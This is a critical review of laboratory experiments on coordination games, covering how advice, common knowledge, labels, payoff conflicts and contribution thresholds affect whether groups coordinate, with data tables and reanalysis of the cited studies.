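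Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit found that success in fixed groups rose from 1 to 56 per cent after written advice, and to 88 per cent when someone also read the advice out. They conclude that a recommendation succeeds in fixed groups only if it is read out. That is true if success means near-perfect coordination, but it understates the effect of the written advice, which was followed by the larger increase. No group took a break without receiving a message, so some of that increase could have come from the chance to start afresh after an interruption. This doesn't affect the comparison between written and spoken advice, which is based on eight groups that only read the advice and seven that also heard it.

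The researchers asked students just before and just after the advice what they expected. Before the advice, 17 per cent of those in the fixed groups predicted that their group's average number would be 1.7, which is possible only if practically everyone picks it. After written advice 63 per cent predicted this, and after spoken advice 83 per cent. The difference between the two kinds of advice was not statistically significant, although the groups' results differed a great deal. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit suggest that small differences in individual beliefs can add up to large ones in group behaviour. The arithmetic supports this, because if each of five people independently has a 63 per cent chance of being this optimistic, all five will be optimistic in about 10 per cent of groups, compared with 39 per cent of groups if each has an 83 per cent chance.

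### Changing groups, and adding a bonus

The same advice did almost nothing for groups whose members changed after every round, although it did change what individual students chose. The researchers estimated that the share picking the top number rose from 19 per cent to about 40 per cent, whether or not the experimenter read the advice aloud. Half the students expected an average of 1.7 across the session, compared with 1 per cent before. But if only 40 per cent of people pick the top number, five people chosen at random will all pick it about 1 per cent of the time.

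The numbers students picked jumped in the first round after the advice and then fell back. Students whose number had been higher than the lowest among the others tended to pick a lower one in the next round. In a re-matched session of 20 students, one person who picks 1.1 costs four others money, and those four may then pick lower numbers in several different groups. Players in fixed groups can repair the damage by continuing to pick 1.7, but re-matched players can't, because the people who saw them do it have moved on.

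Each of these re-matched conditions had only 40 students in two sessions, so the gap between 8 and 5 per cent is not meaningful, and the results do not show that reading aloud never helps strangers. The difficulty of coordinating under random re-matching seems robust, however. In *Team versus individual behavior in the minimum effort coordination game*, Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and So (2015) had groups of five two-person teams play the game. The teams coordinated at least as well as individuals when groups were fixed, but coordination failure was widespread when groups were randomly re-matched.

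A cash bonus worked better than advice in the re-matched groups. In two other sessions the experimenter announced that each player would get an extra 50 cents whenever all five picked 1.7 in a round. After that, no group had a lowest number of 1.1, and in 66 per cent of rounds the lowest number was 1.6 or 1.7. Theory would predict some improvement, because the bonus lowers how sure a player choosing between the top and bottom numbers must be that each of the four others will pick the top one, from 84 per cent to about 72.

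Yet the payoffs may not have been the only reason. In one further session, 15 students read about the bonus on paper and nobody announced it aloud. They did no better than students who had received only advice. The bonus lowered the confidence they needed by just as much as when it was read aloud, so something about the public announcement seems to have mattered too. One session is weak evidence, and Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit mention it only in a footnote. But they also cite an experiment by Jordi Brandts and David Cooper in which bonuses helped fixed groups out of a bad equilibrium and larger bonuses worked no better than small ones. If bonuses helped only by reducing the confidence players need, one would expect larger ones to help more.

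### Levels of knowledge in pairs

None of these experiments gave players advice without telling them whether everyone else had received it. (In the generational experiment, the private messages differed from player to player.) Devetag and colleagues set out to test how many levels of knowledge are necessary. Ninety students at Luiss university in Rome played the minimum-effort game in pairs, with a new partner drawn at random in each of 13 rounds. Two players earned 13 euros each if both chose 7 and 7 euros each if both chose 1, while a player who chose 7 when the other chose 1 earned 1 euro. At the end, the computer picked one round at random, and the students were paid their earnings from it.

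After three rounds without advice, the sessions went four ways:

- Some students carried on without advice.
- Others saw a suggestion on their screens before every round, to the effect that they should pick 7 because both players would then earn the maximum of 13. Nothing on the screen indicated that anyone else had received it. This was meant to produce first-level mutual knowledge.
- A third set saw the same suggestion in every round and had to click to send it to their partner. They received it from the partner in turn, confirmed that they had read it, and learned that the partner had read theirs. This gave them second-level mutual knowledge.
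- In the remaining sessions the experimenter read the suggestion aloud once, before round 4, which made it common knowledge.

| Advice | Students | Both players chose 7, rounds 4 to 13 | Average forecast of the others' choices in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13.8% | 4.57 |
| Private, on screen | 30 | 27.3% | 5.47 |
| Exchanged with the partner | 26 | 52% | 6.18 |
| Read aloud | 18 | 28.8% | 5.88 |

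Devetag and colleagues found that coordination was no better with common knowledge than with private advice, and that exchanging messages worked better than either. They had expected coordination to improve with each added level of knowledge.

Repetition may have affected this ranking, because the students who heard the advice heard it once, while the others saw it again before each of the ten rounds. The researchers therefore looked at round 4 alone, right after the announcement. About 80 per cent of students who had exchanged messages chose 7, compared with 60 per cent of those who had heard the advice and slightly fewer of those who had read it privately. So repetition does not explain why the exchanged messages did best, although it may explain why the spoken advice did no better than the private advice in later rounds.

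The wording of the exchanged messages is a more serious problem. The text "We suggest you to pick number 7" appeared to each student as a message from the partner, who had clicked to send it. A student could easily take it as the partner's own proposal and feel bound by having made the same proposal in return. After a referee raised this point, Devetag and colleagues ran three more sessions with the same exchange of clicks but a new text making clear that the suggestion came only from the experimenter. Most of the advantage disappeared. Students chose 7 about as often as those who had received private or spoken advice, and far less often than those in the original exchange. Pairs in which both chose 7 were still somewhat more common than with private advice. On this evidence, something close to a promise had helped most, and second-level knowledge added little by itself.

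The students who received private advice also probably did not think of it as private. They had no information about what was on other screens, but their forecasts of other people's choices were almost a full point higher than those of students without advice. Devetag and colleagues infer that the students assumed everyone had received the same suggestion. That assumption was sensible, since they were all in the same laboratory with identical instructions. It also fits the tendency De Freitas and colleagues found among readers of stories to assume that others know what they know. The experiment therefore compared advice that students believed was shared with advice they knew was shared, and belief may be enough in a pair where an even chance suffices.

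However, at least one student with private advice still chose 1 in round 4, and at least one forecast an average of 1. In a larger group, a single student choosing 1 would be enough to ruin the result for everyone. The lowest choice was 3 among students who had exchanged messages and 2 among those who had heard the advice aloud. These figures come from Devetag and colleagues' table of results, but they contradict the paper's statement that every form of advice eliminated both the choice of 1 and the expectation that others would choose it.

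The statistical results also need caution. The researchers counted every choice as a separate observation, but students in a session kept meeting one another, so one person's bad experience could influence many later choices. Strictly, only the sessions are independent, and there were just two or three for each kind of advice. The gap between 52 per cent and the rest is large enough to take seriously. The similarity between 27.3 and 28.8 per cent is much weaker evidence, since two sessions cannot show that reading aloud has no effect.

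Devetag and colleagues also argue that the students were not just obeying the experimenter, because the advice made them more optimistic about other people, raising their forecasts along with their choices. But a student who expects the others to obey will also become more optimistic, and then has a self-interested reason to choose 7. Public advice may therefore work partly through obedience, or the expectation of it.

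### Why the results differ

The experiments' results appear to conflict sharply. After the same kind of advice, 88 per cent of fixed groups of five in Auckland succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of re-matched groups there and 29 per cent of pairs in Rome. Stakes do not explain these differences, because the two Auckland results come from identical payoffs. The odds required were also the same in both cities, since a player choosing between the top and bottom numbers needed an even chance that the others would all pick the top one to justify choosing it. The sums did differ, and a student in Rome who dropped from 7 euros to 1 in the only round that counted may have felt the risk more than one in Auckland who lost 30 cents in a single round.

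Group size explains much of the difference between the results in Rome and those in Auckland's re-matched groups. If 60 per cent of people choose the top number, as they did in Rome right after hearing the advice, both players will choose it in 36 per cent of pairs drawn at random, but all five will choose it in only 8 per cent of groups of five. That is close to what happened in Auckland, so the advice may have had a similar effect on individuals in both places. Larger groups also find coordination harder because each person needs more confidence in each of the others.

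Keeping the same group together accounts for most of what remains. It also helps explain why groups of eight could reach the best outcome after hearing advice from their predecessors, while re-matched groups of five hardly ever did. Each group of eight stayed together for all ten rounds. Once its members had reached 7, they could see that the advice had worked, and nobody joined from a less successful group.

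Written advice failed in the fixed groups of eight but worked more than half the time in Auckland's fixed groups of five, and group size and re-matching cannot fully explain the difference. Devetag and colleagues attribute it to the content of the advice as well as group size. An experimenter's sheet recommends the same number to everybody, while eight players who have just lost money to one another are unlikely to give such consistent advice.

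Players who announce their own plans before a round have a similar difficulty. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann had groups of nine play eight rounds with the original payoffs, and let the players announce before each round which number they planned to choose. Everyone saw how many players had announced each number, so the messages were as public as any adviser's, but they were not always unanimous. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit work out from the players' earnings that everyone chose 7 throughout in only one of eight sessions. Several of the other sessions may have come close to this demanding standard.

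The results for pairs in the 2006 stag hunt and pairs in Rome are harder to reconcile. With comparable advice, over 90 per cent of pairs succeeded in the stag hunt and under 30 per cent in Rome. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted success. Players in the stag hunt had two options, so they either followed the advice or rejected it, while players in Rome had seven and could follow it partway. The average choice in Rome right after the spoken advice was 5.83, up from about 5 without advice. If one player chose 7 and the other 6, they earned 11 and 12 euros, close to the maximum, but the pair counted as a failure. The students in Rome had also just played three rounds without advice, and most had seen coordination fail. Those earlier failures are a less convincing explanation, because Auckland's fixed groups recovered from five such rounds.

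### Reading the rules aloud

If reading advice aloud matters because it shows players what the others have heard, reading the rules aloud might matter too. A failed replication got economists interested in this possibility. In 2011, Roy Chen and Yan Chen reported a University of Michigan experiment in which strangers formed groups, chatted online with their own group about who had painted certain pictures, and then played a minimum-effort game in pairs. Pairs from the same group chose higher effort than pairs from different groups. A large replication project repeated the experiment in Singapore a few years later and found no such difference. It then emerged that the experimenters in Singapore had let participants read the rules on their own screens, while the original experimenters had also read them aloud.

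In *Common Knowledge in Coordination Games*, Chen, Chen and Riyanto (2017) registered a plan to test whether this was the cause. They conjectured that common knowledge is critical for members of the same group to coordinate well. In 28 sessions with 336 students at Nanyang Technological University, they independently varied whether partners came from the same group and whether the experimenter read the rules aloud. They pooled the results with the Michigan data, the failed replication at the National University of Singapore and a new set of sessions there.

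Effort could range from 110 to 170. In the pooled data, when the experimenter had read the rules aloud, players with partners from their own group chose effort about 18 points higher than players with partners from the other group. When players had only read the rules on screen, the difference was about 7 points and not statistically significant. Reading aloud made no difference to players whose partners came from the other group. These results support the conjecture, but only for people who had some other reason to expect cooperation. Similarly, volunteers who had chanted in unison joined the stag hunt more often than those who had taken turns, though all had heard the same rules.

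The support is weaker than it looks in the pooled results. Only the Nanyang sessions randomly assigned students to hear the rules or not, and effort between members of the same group was about 4 points higher there when they heard the rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the effect came from the National University of Singapore, where it was about 17 points. But that comparison is between the failed replication and sessions that Roy Chen ran later, and participants in the replication also had no paper copy of the instructions. The results at Nanyang also differed between its two experimenters. When nobody read the rules aloud in one experimenter's sessions, players with partners from their own group chose effort about 19 points higher than players with partners from outside it. The other experimenter's sessions showed no such difference.

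## Focal points when people prefer different outcomes

Most of the advice in these experiments was to play an equilibrium that paid everyone more than any other. But people who want to coordinate often prefer different outcomes. Suppose Ann and Bob must each pick Left or Right without talking. If both pick Left, Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 5. If both pick Right, Ann gets 5 and Bob gets 6. If they pick differently, both get nothing. Game theorists call this kind of game the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities.

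Both picking Left and both picking Right are equilibria, but neither is best for both players, because Ann prefers one and Bob the other. The rule "Choose what is best for all" therefore rules out only a mismatch. The equilibria also tie on total payoff, which is 11 in each, and on risk dominance, because the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is 30 in each. Even players who reason as a team need something besides the payoffs to decide between Left and Right. Common knowledge that both equilibria are efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse, does not help Ann and Bob pick the same one.

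In a third equilibrium, each player picks their favourite with probability 6/11. They then match slightly less than half the time and average 2.73 each. If they coordinated, even the player who gave way would get nearly twice as much.

A label could help them. If Right is the more prominent option, Ann should pick it if she thinks there is at least a 55 per cent chance that Bob will, and Bob should pick it if he thinks there is at least a 45 per cent chance that Ann will. Both figures are well below the 70 per cent needed in the 7-or-10 stag hunt, so one might expect even a weak hint to be enough.

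### Labels when nobody cares which outcome occurs

Schelling expected labels to work in games where players prefer different outcomes. His evidence came from informal experiments with pure coordination games, which he reported in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called unscientific. In the most famous one, people had to meet in New York City without having agreed on a place. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) recount in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* that people in such situations coordinated better than conventional game theory predicts, because they used details that didn't affect their payoffs.

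Schelling thought people would also use focal points when their interests conflicted. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes his example of two army commanders who both want to stop advancing without a battle. A river may be the obvious place to stop, even if it leaves one side with more territory. Schelling wrote that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal," and the disadvantaged commander has to accept the river because there is no other line that both sides expect.

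Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested pure coordination games under controlled conditions, and many researchers have since confirmed that labels alone produce far more coordination than chance would. They usually report the probability that two participants drawn at random chose the same option, which doesn't depend on how participants were paired. With two options, this coordination rate is 50 per cent if people choose at random and 82 per cent if nine in ten choose the same option.

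### A difference of ten cents

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether labels still work when the players want different outcomes. They first ran an unpaid trial in Chicago. The instructions, in the paper's web appendix, asked people to imagine playing with a student from the University of Chicago. Each player would choose between the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. In one version, each would get $100 if both chose the same building. In two other versions, the second player would get more if they met at the Sears Tower, and the first player would get more if they met at the AT&T Building. The extra amount was $1 in one of these versions and $10 in the other.

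The main experiment used real money and plainer labels. Students in a class chose X or Y and earned $5 each if they matched. In the unequal versions, the second player earned more if both chose X and the first player earned more if both chose Y. The extra amount was 10 cents, $1 or $5.

| Game | Extra for the favoured player | First players choosing Sears or X | Second players choosing Sears or X | Coordination rate |
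|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyscrapers | None | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Skyscrapers | $1 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Skyscrapers | $10 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X or Y | None | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X or Y | $0.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X or Y | $1 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| X or Y | $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

An extra 10 cents reduced the coordination rate from 64 to 38 per cent, which is worse than two people would do by tossing coins. The students' average expected earnings fell from about $3.20 to about $1.90.

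In the 10-cent version, most students in both roles chose the option that paid the other person more. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the option that paid them more. In both cases the two players tended to choose different options, so greed alone does not explain their failure to coordinate.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich explain this reversal with a level-k model, in which each player chooses the best reply to someone one level less sophisticated. Crawford (2008) sets out the model in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*. Suppose that in the unequal games level-0 players have a 52 per cent chance of choosing the option that pays them more. A level-1 first player then expects the second player to choose X with probability 0.52.

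- In the 10-cent game, X is worth 0.52 × $5, or $2.60, to the first player, and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45. She gives way and picks X. A second player at level 1 reasons in the same way and picks Y.
- In the $1 game, X is still worth $2.60 to the first player, but Y is now worth 0.48 × $6, or $2.88. She picks Y, and the second player picks X.
- Level-2 players reply to level-1 players, so they do the opposite in each game.

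If 70 per cent of players are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, the model predicts that 70 per cent of first players and 30 per cent of second players will choose X in the 10-cent game. It predicts the reverse in the other two unequal games. The actual figures are within 10 percentage points of these predictions. When the payoffs are equal, the model predicts that everyone will choose X, but only 76 per cent did.

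The fit is less impressive than it looks because it requires level-0 players to choose their better-paid option between 50.5 and 54.5 per cent of the time, a range the researchers derived from the results they were explaining. With the same mix of levels, the model also predicts a gap of 40 percentage points between first and second players in the unequal skyscraper games, where the actual gap was 3. Nobody earned anything in those games, so people may have answered less carefully. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, expect level-k reasoning to be part of the full explanation but say researchers still need to work out how it interacts with team reasoning.

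Conflicting preferences may change how people think about the game as well as what they calculate. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, cite an experiment by Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski that studied players' reasoning directly. Team reasoning was more common when the payoffs were equal, and level-k reasoning in the battle of the sexes.

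### Higher stakes

With only $5 to gain, the students may not have thought hard about how to coordinate. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested whether more money would help. They had 288 students at the University of East Anglia each choose one of two slips of paper, marked A and B, and paid both members of a pair if their choices matched. In the unequal versions, a match paid one player a fifth more than the other, and the letter they matched on determined which player got more.

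| Payoff for a match | Equal payoffs: share choosing A | Equal payoffs: coordination rate | Unequal payoffs: coordination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 (or £0.50 and £0.60) | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| £5 (or £5 and £6) | 83% | 72% | 50% |
| £15 (or £15 and £18) | 98% | 96% | 50% |

Raising the payoffs from £5 to £15 made coordination almost perfect when they were equal, but when they were unequal, students in both roles split about evenly between A and B at every stake. With only 24 students in each role at each stake, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 96 and 50 per cent.

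This experiment also rules out a possible flaw in the earlier one. The answer sheets for X and Y showed the payoffs next to each option only in the unequal versions, which might have drawn attention to the conflict. Parravano and Poulsen printed the payoffs on every slip, and the label still failed when the payoffs were unequal. But their players did not choose as the level-k model predicts. With payoffs of £5 and £6, the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the players who preferred B and 70 per cent of those who preferred A would choose A. The actual figures were 50 and 42 per cent.

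### A more prominent label

Rojo Arjona and colleagues suspected that conflict distracts people from the label. If one of Schelling's lost couple prefers to meet in the sports section and the other at the travel desk, both may start wondering who will get their way and forget the lost-and-found stand.

The researchers therefore tried to make the label harder to overlook. They showed 210 participants pies with one red slice, and two players earned money only if they picked the same slice. The pies had 2, 3, 7 or 11 slices, and each participant saw only one size. In the unequal versions, the red slice paid one player more, and one white slice paid the other player more by the same amount. Any remaining white slices paid the same as red.

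| Payoffs on the red slice | Chose red, 2 slices | Chose red, 11 slices | Coordination rate, 2 slices | Coordination rate, 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 70% | 92% | 58% | 85% |
| 10.10 and 10 | 54% | 77% | 50% | 61% |
| 11 and 10 | 53% | 72% | 50% | 58% |
| 13 and 8 | 55% | 72% | 49% | 57% |
| 15 and 6 | 54% | 72% | 49% | 57% |

With two slices, a conflict of interest again reduced coordination to about the level of chance. With eleven slices, most people chose red even when the payoffs were very unequal. But the stronger label raised the coordination rate by only 8 to 11 percentage points where interests conflicted, compared with 27 points where they didn't. Ten of the eleven slices also favoured the same player, which could have made that player's advantage seem like the normal result. This, rather than colour, may explain some of the improvement.

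A strong label can also draw people away from the best outcome. In another version, red paid each player 10 and one white slice paid each player 11. With two slices, 96 per cent chose the white slice that paid 11, and the coordination rate was 93 per cent. With eleven slices, only 73 per cent chose it, and the rate fell to 59 per cent.

Another 98 people saw all four sizes of pie. When the payoffs were 11 and 10, 77 per cent of them chose red from the two-slice pie, compared with 53 per cent of those who had seen only two-slice pies. They learned no results until the end, so they could not have picked this up from earlier successes. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that these participants recognised red as a solution in the larger pies and applied the rule to the smaller ones. Deciding with someone else may also help. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng describe an experiment in which teams of two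 followed labels more often than individuals, especially when the payoffs differed only slightly.

### Dividing things instead of matching

In all these games, the players had to make the same choice. Bargainers usually have to claim different things, and labels keep more of their effect in that setting. In a 2013 experiment that Isoni, Sugden and Zheng review, two players sat at opposite sides of a table on a screen, with two valuable discs between them. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claims. Both kept what they had claimed if they claimed different discs, but got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some versions one disc was closer to each player, and in others both discs were equally far from both players. The table shows what share of the available money the players could expect to earn.

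| Values of the two discs | One disc closer to each player | Both discs equally far away |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

With discs worth 6 and 5, about three quarters of the players on each side claimed the closer disc, including those for whom it was the less valuable one. Closeness may have worked better than the labels X and Y because it links each disc to a particular player. Its advantage shrank as the values moved apart, and with discs worth 10 and 1 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

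Players may also aim for an equal split instead of one based on labels. In 1992, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden gave each player four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and each player separately demanded a share of it. If the demands totalled more than £10, neither player got anything. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. Of the players who held three, 52 per cent still demanded £5 and only 12 per cent demanded the £7.50 that matched their share of the aces. Another 24 per cent demanded £6, apparently as a compromise.

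Singling out a player can work better than singling out an option. Russell Cooper and colleagues used a battle of the sexes game in which each equilibrium gave the favoured player 600 points and the other 200. Without any cue, both players chose the first player's favourite equilibrium in 19 per cent of cases. This rose to 62 per cent when the first player moved first, even though the second player could not see the move. It reached 96 per cent when the first player could send a message about their planned choice. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng suggest that such cues may resolve conflicts more easily because they directly identify who gets more.

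The cue people use to coordinate may be unfair. In experiments by Håkan Holm in Sweden, both men and women chose the outcome they preferred more often when they knew they were playing with a woman. This helped mixed pairs coordinate, to the woman's disadvantage, but made two women more likely to fail to coordinate.

### Hiding who gains more

In these experiments, the conflict between the players' interests was common knowledge. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know exactly how much an agreement is worth to others, or even to themselves. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues therefore expected labels to work better if players knew less about the payoffs. They used the same kind of table, but each disc could be worth different amounts to the two players, for example £10 to one and £11 to the other.

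In one condition, players knew only what each disc was worth to themselves, so they could not tell whether they both preferred the same division of the discs. If each had simply taken the closer disc, they would always have agreed and both earned at least £10. But players let their private information influence their claims, although it could not help them coordinate. If anything, they coordinated less well than players who knew that their interests conflicted.

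In another condition, players knew that one disc was worth £10 to them and the other £11, but not which was which. Neither player had any reason to prefer one disc to the other, so the researchers predicted as much coordination as with equal payoffs. Making the conflict less obvious in this way helped players make better use of the label than when they knew which disc was worth more to them, but they still coordinated less than with equal payoffs.

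Unequal payoffs could make coordination harder either because players dislike getting less than their partner or because they want different equilibria. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated these two effects with the pizza night game. A couple can meet at either of two pizza restaurants, and the wife likes pizza more than her husband does. She therefore gets more than he does wherever they meet, but neither of them cares which restaurant they choose. In a laboratory version with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4, players agreed more often than in the battle of the sexes, though less often than when payoffs were equal. Inequality therefore reduces coordination somewhat, but conflict over which equilibrium to choose reduces it more.

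Common knowledge of what is efficient helps less when people must also settle who gets more. This can happen even when one outcome is at least as good for both players. In an experiment by Zoe Bett and colleagues, described by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, two players could coordinate on payoffs of 7 and 6 or on 6 each. Only 60 per cent of players in each role chose the first option, although it gave one player more and the other no less. When the equal option paid each player less than 6, the great majority chose the unequal option, which was then better for both.

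Drawing attention to the shared gain helps somewhat. Rojo Arjona and colleagues cite an experiment by Penczynski and others (2021) that split each payoff to highlight the part both players had an interest in securing. Players coordinated better when this part was highly prominent, but their conflicting preferences still reduced coordination.

Communication may make the label less important. In a 2014 version of the bargaining table, players had 90 seconds to make and revise claims that both could see. They rarely left any disc unclaimed, and of the divisions that used all the money, they preferred the least unequal. Closeness influenced who got the larger share only when several divisions did equally well on both counts.

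## Public goods that need a minimum total contribution

People who all want a shared good may still disagree about who should pay for it. Economists study this problem using threshold public goods, which are shared benefits that a group gets only if its members' contributions reach a set total. Suppose five people have 20 tokens each and decide, at the same time and without talking, how many to put into a common fund. If the fund reaches 50 tokens, each person receives 25, including anyone who gave nothing. If it falls short, nobody receives anything and the contributors lose what they gave.

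If nobody gives, everyone ends up with 20 tokens. No one can do better by giving alone, because one person's 20 tokens would still leave the fund 30 short, so giving nothing is an equilibrium. If everyone gives 10, each person keeps 10 and receives 25, for a total of 35. Anyone who gave less would bring the fund below 50 and end up with at most 20, and anyone who gave more would waste the extra, so everyone giving 10 is also an equilibrium.

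The same is true of every other split that adds up to exactly 50. For example, two people could give 20 each, one could give 10 and two could give nothing, which would leave them with 25, 25, 35, 45 and 45. The two largest contributors end up with the least, but either would have only 20 if they gave nothing. If people can give only whole tokens, there are 116,601 ways to reach exactly 50. All of them leave the group with 175 tokens in total, compared with 100 if nobody gives.

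As in the stag hunt, everyone prefers success to failure. But no equilibrium is best for everyone, because each contributor would rather have a split in which they gave less. If all five know that the fund needs 50 tokens, they have a common target but not an agreed way to divide it. Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, consider the equal split a natural focal point. An equal split is easy to find when all members have the same number of tokens and gain the same amount, but groups with unequal members or several possible projects may need further help, such as suggested contributions.

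### What a contributor risks

Suppose all five people have noticed the equal split, so each will give either 10 tokens or nothing. Someone who gives 10 ends up with 35 if all the others give too, and with 10 if anyone doesn't. Someone who gives nothing keeps 20. Giving therefore yields more on average if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that all four others will give. If they decide independently, each must be about 80 per cent likely to give.

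The figure of 40 per cent is the cost of the project divided by its total benefit, or 50 divided by 125. Economists usually use the inverse of this ratio, called the step return, which is 2.5 here. If each person received 50 tokens instead of 25, the step return would be 5 and a 20 per cent chance would be enough.

A refund also lowers the confidence a contributor needs. If people get all their tokens back when the fund falls short, someone who gives 10 can't end up with less than 20. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, combines these effects in a formula for the chance of success when everyone chooses between an equal share and nothing:

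1 − [(1 − *r*) / (*S* − *r*)]^(1/(*n* − 1))

Here *S* is the step return, *n* is the number of people and *r* is the share of a contribution that people get back after a failure. The part after the minus sign is the probability of giving that each of the others must reach, so the formula predicts more success when people need less confidence. Applied to the example, it gives these results:

| Version of the example | Predicted success |
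|---|---|
| As described | 20% |
| Each person receives 50 tokens instead of 25 | 33% |
| Contributors get half their tokens back after a failure | 29% |
| Ten people and a target of 100 tokens | 10% |
| Contributors get all their tokens back after a failure | 100% |

The directions of these effects agree with Croson and Marks's 2000 meta-analysis of earlier experiments. According to Feige's summary, groups succeeded more often when the step return was higher and when they had a refund, and less often when they were larger or when members could give only everything or nothing.

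The predicted levels are less accurate. Groups with a full refund are predicted to succeed every time, but they don't. Marks and Croson (1999), in *The Effect of Incomplete Information in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment*, report that groups of five in Bagnoli and McKee's 1991 experiment succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time with a refund. In another experiment with refunds, by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, groups succeeded 43 to 57 per cent of the time. Alberti and Cartwright put the typical rate at 40 to 60 per cent.

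Groups can fail despite a refund because members can give amounts between zero and 10 tokens. A person who expects the others to give 45 would rather give 5 than 10. If several people give less for this reason, the fund falls short, though nobody loses any tokens. Alberti and Cartwright argue that a refund changes the risk of holding back, but not the incentive to do so. They interpret earlier experiments as showing that such rules have more effect on the spread of contributions than on how often groups succeed. This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis and with the direct test by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, in which a refund did help.

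If people hold back because they hope others will pay, they should stop doing so when everyone's money is needed. If the five people have 10 tokens each instead of 20, they can reach 50 only if all of them give everything. With a full refund, nobody can lose by trying. Alberti and Cartwright varied the number of tokens in an experiment with 120 students at the University of Kent, who played in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds. Groups succeeded relatively often when members had to give most of their tokens, and also when members had so many that a few people could pay for everything. They did worst in between, when the cost was substantial for each member but no one's contribution was critical.

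The size of the gain matters separately from the step return. If every amount in the example doubled, the step return would still be 2.5, but each person would gain 30 tokens from an equal split instead of 15. Cadsby, Croson and colleagues (2008) compared the two measures in *Step return versus net reward*. From this and earlier work, Alberti and Cartwright conclude that groups with more to gain are less successful than others at first, but more successful once they have experience.

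A group's early experience can affect whether it meets the same target later. In *One Step at a Time*, Asher, Casaburi and colleagues (2008) had groups of four play ten rounds with thresholds that either rose from 10 to 100 points or fell from 100 to 10. There were no refunds, and players knew the thresholds in advance. When the threshold was 60, groups with rising thresholds met it nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for groups with falling thresholds. Most groups with falling thresholds had already failed several times by then, because they could meet the first targets only by contributing everything they had. In the part of the experiment that players completed first, a rising sequence was no more profitable at thresholds of 50 and 60 than a constant threshold of 55. The difference between rising and falling sequences may therefore be due more to the harm from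 early failure than to the benefit of early success.

### Telling everyone that everyone knows the threshold

In these calculations, everyone knows the target and can rely on the others to know it. *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) reports three preregistered experiments on what happens when people can't rely on others to know the target. The experiments had 5,580 participants in total on the online platform Mechanical Turk.

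Each participant joined a group of six, received 30 cents and either gave all of it or kept it. The researchers doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the six, so each contribution paid 10 cents to every member. But if fewer than a set number of people gave, all the contributions were lost. The required number was two, four or six, and it changes the game considerably:

- When all six had to give, everyone got 60 cents if they all did. A contributor got nothing if anyone held back, and a person who gave nothing kept 30 cents. This is a stag hunt with six players, in which giving pays if there is at least an even chance that all five others will give.
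- When four had to give and exactly four did, contributors ended up with 40 cents and the other two with 70. No contributor could gain by withdrawing, since that would leave 30 cents, but everyone would rather be one of the two who gave nothing.
- When two had to give and exactly two did, the contributors ended up with 20 cents each, less than the 30 they started with. Giving never paid, whatever the others did.

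In the common-knowledge condition, participants read that everyone in their group had seen the same threshold and knew that the others had seen it. In the private-knowledge condition, participants learned the threshold but read that only they knew it for certain. The table shows how many participants contributed.

| Experiment | Contributors needed | Private knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
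| 1 | 2 of 6 | 70% | 78% |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 72% | 72% |
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 65% | 78% |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 72% | 78% |
| 2 | 6 of 6 | 76% | 81% |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 77% | 82% |
| 3 | 6 of 6 | 79% | 85% |

Across all thresholds, common knowledge raised giving from 69 to 76 per cent in the first experiment, from 74 to 80 in the second and from 78 to 83 in the third. All three differences were statistically significant, though several differences at individual thresholds were not. The first experiment suggested that common knowledge made no difference when four people had to give, but the later two did not replicate this result.

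The effect on individuals is small, but it could matter more for groups that need every member to contribute. If six people each give with probability 0.79, all six will give 24 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent at a probability of 0.85. Even at 0.85, the chance that a contributor's five partners all give is only 44 per cent. Giving is then worth about 27 cents on average, slightly less than the 30 cents from holding back.

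Most participants gave more readily than their own earnings justified. In the version that needed two contributors, common knowledge raised giving by 8 points even though giving was never profitable. In a version with no threshold, half the participants gave in the first experiment and about two thirds in the second. Many people apparently wanted to cooperate or thought 30 cents was too little to worry about, so their choices are weak evidence of how people solve a coordination dilemma when serious money is at stake.

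The researchers kept about 64 per cent of the people they recruited. Most of the others dropped out or failed questions about the rules. The share excluded was similar across conditions, so the exclusions probably didn't produce the effect. But the results come from people who understood the instructions, and a real group would also include people who didn't.

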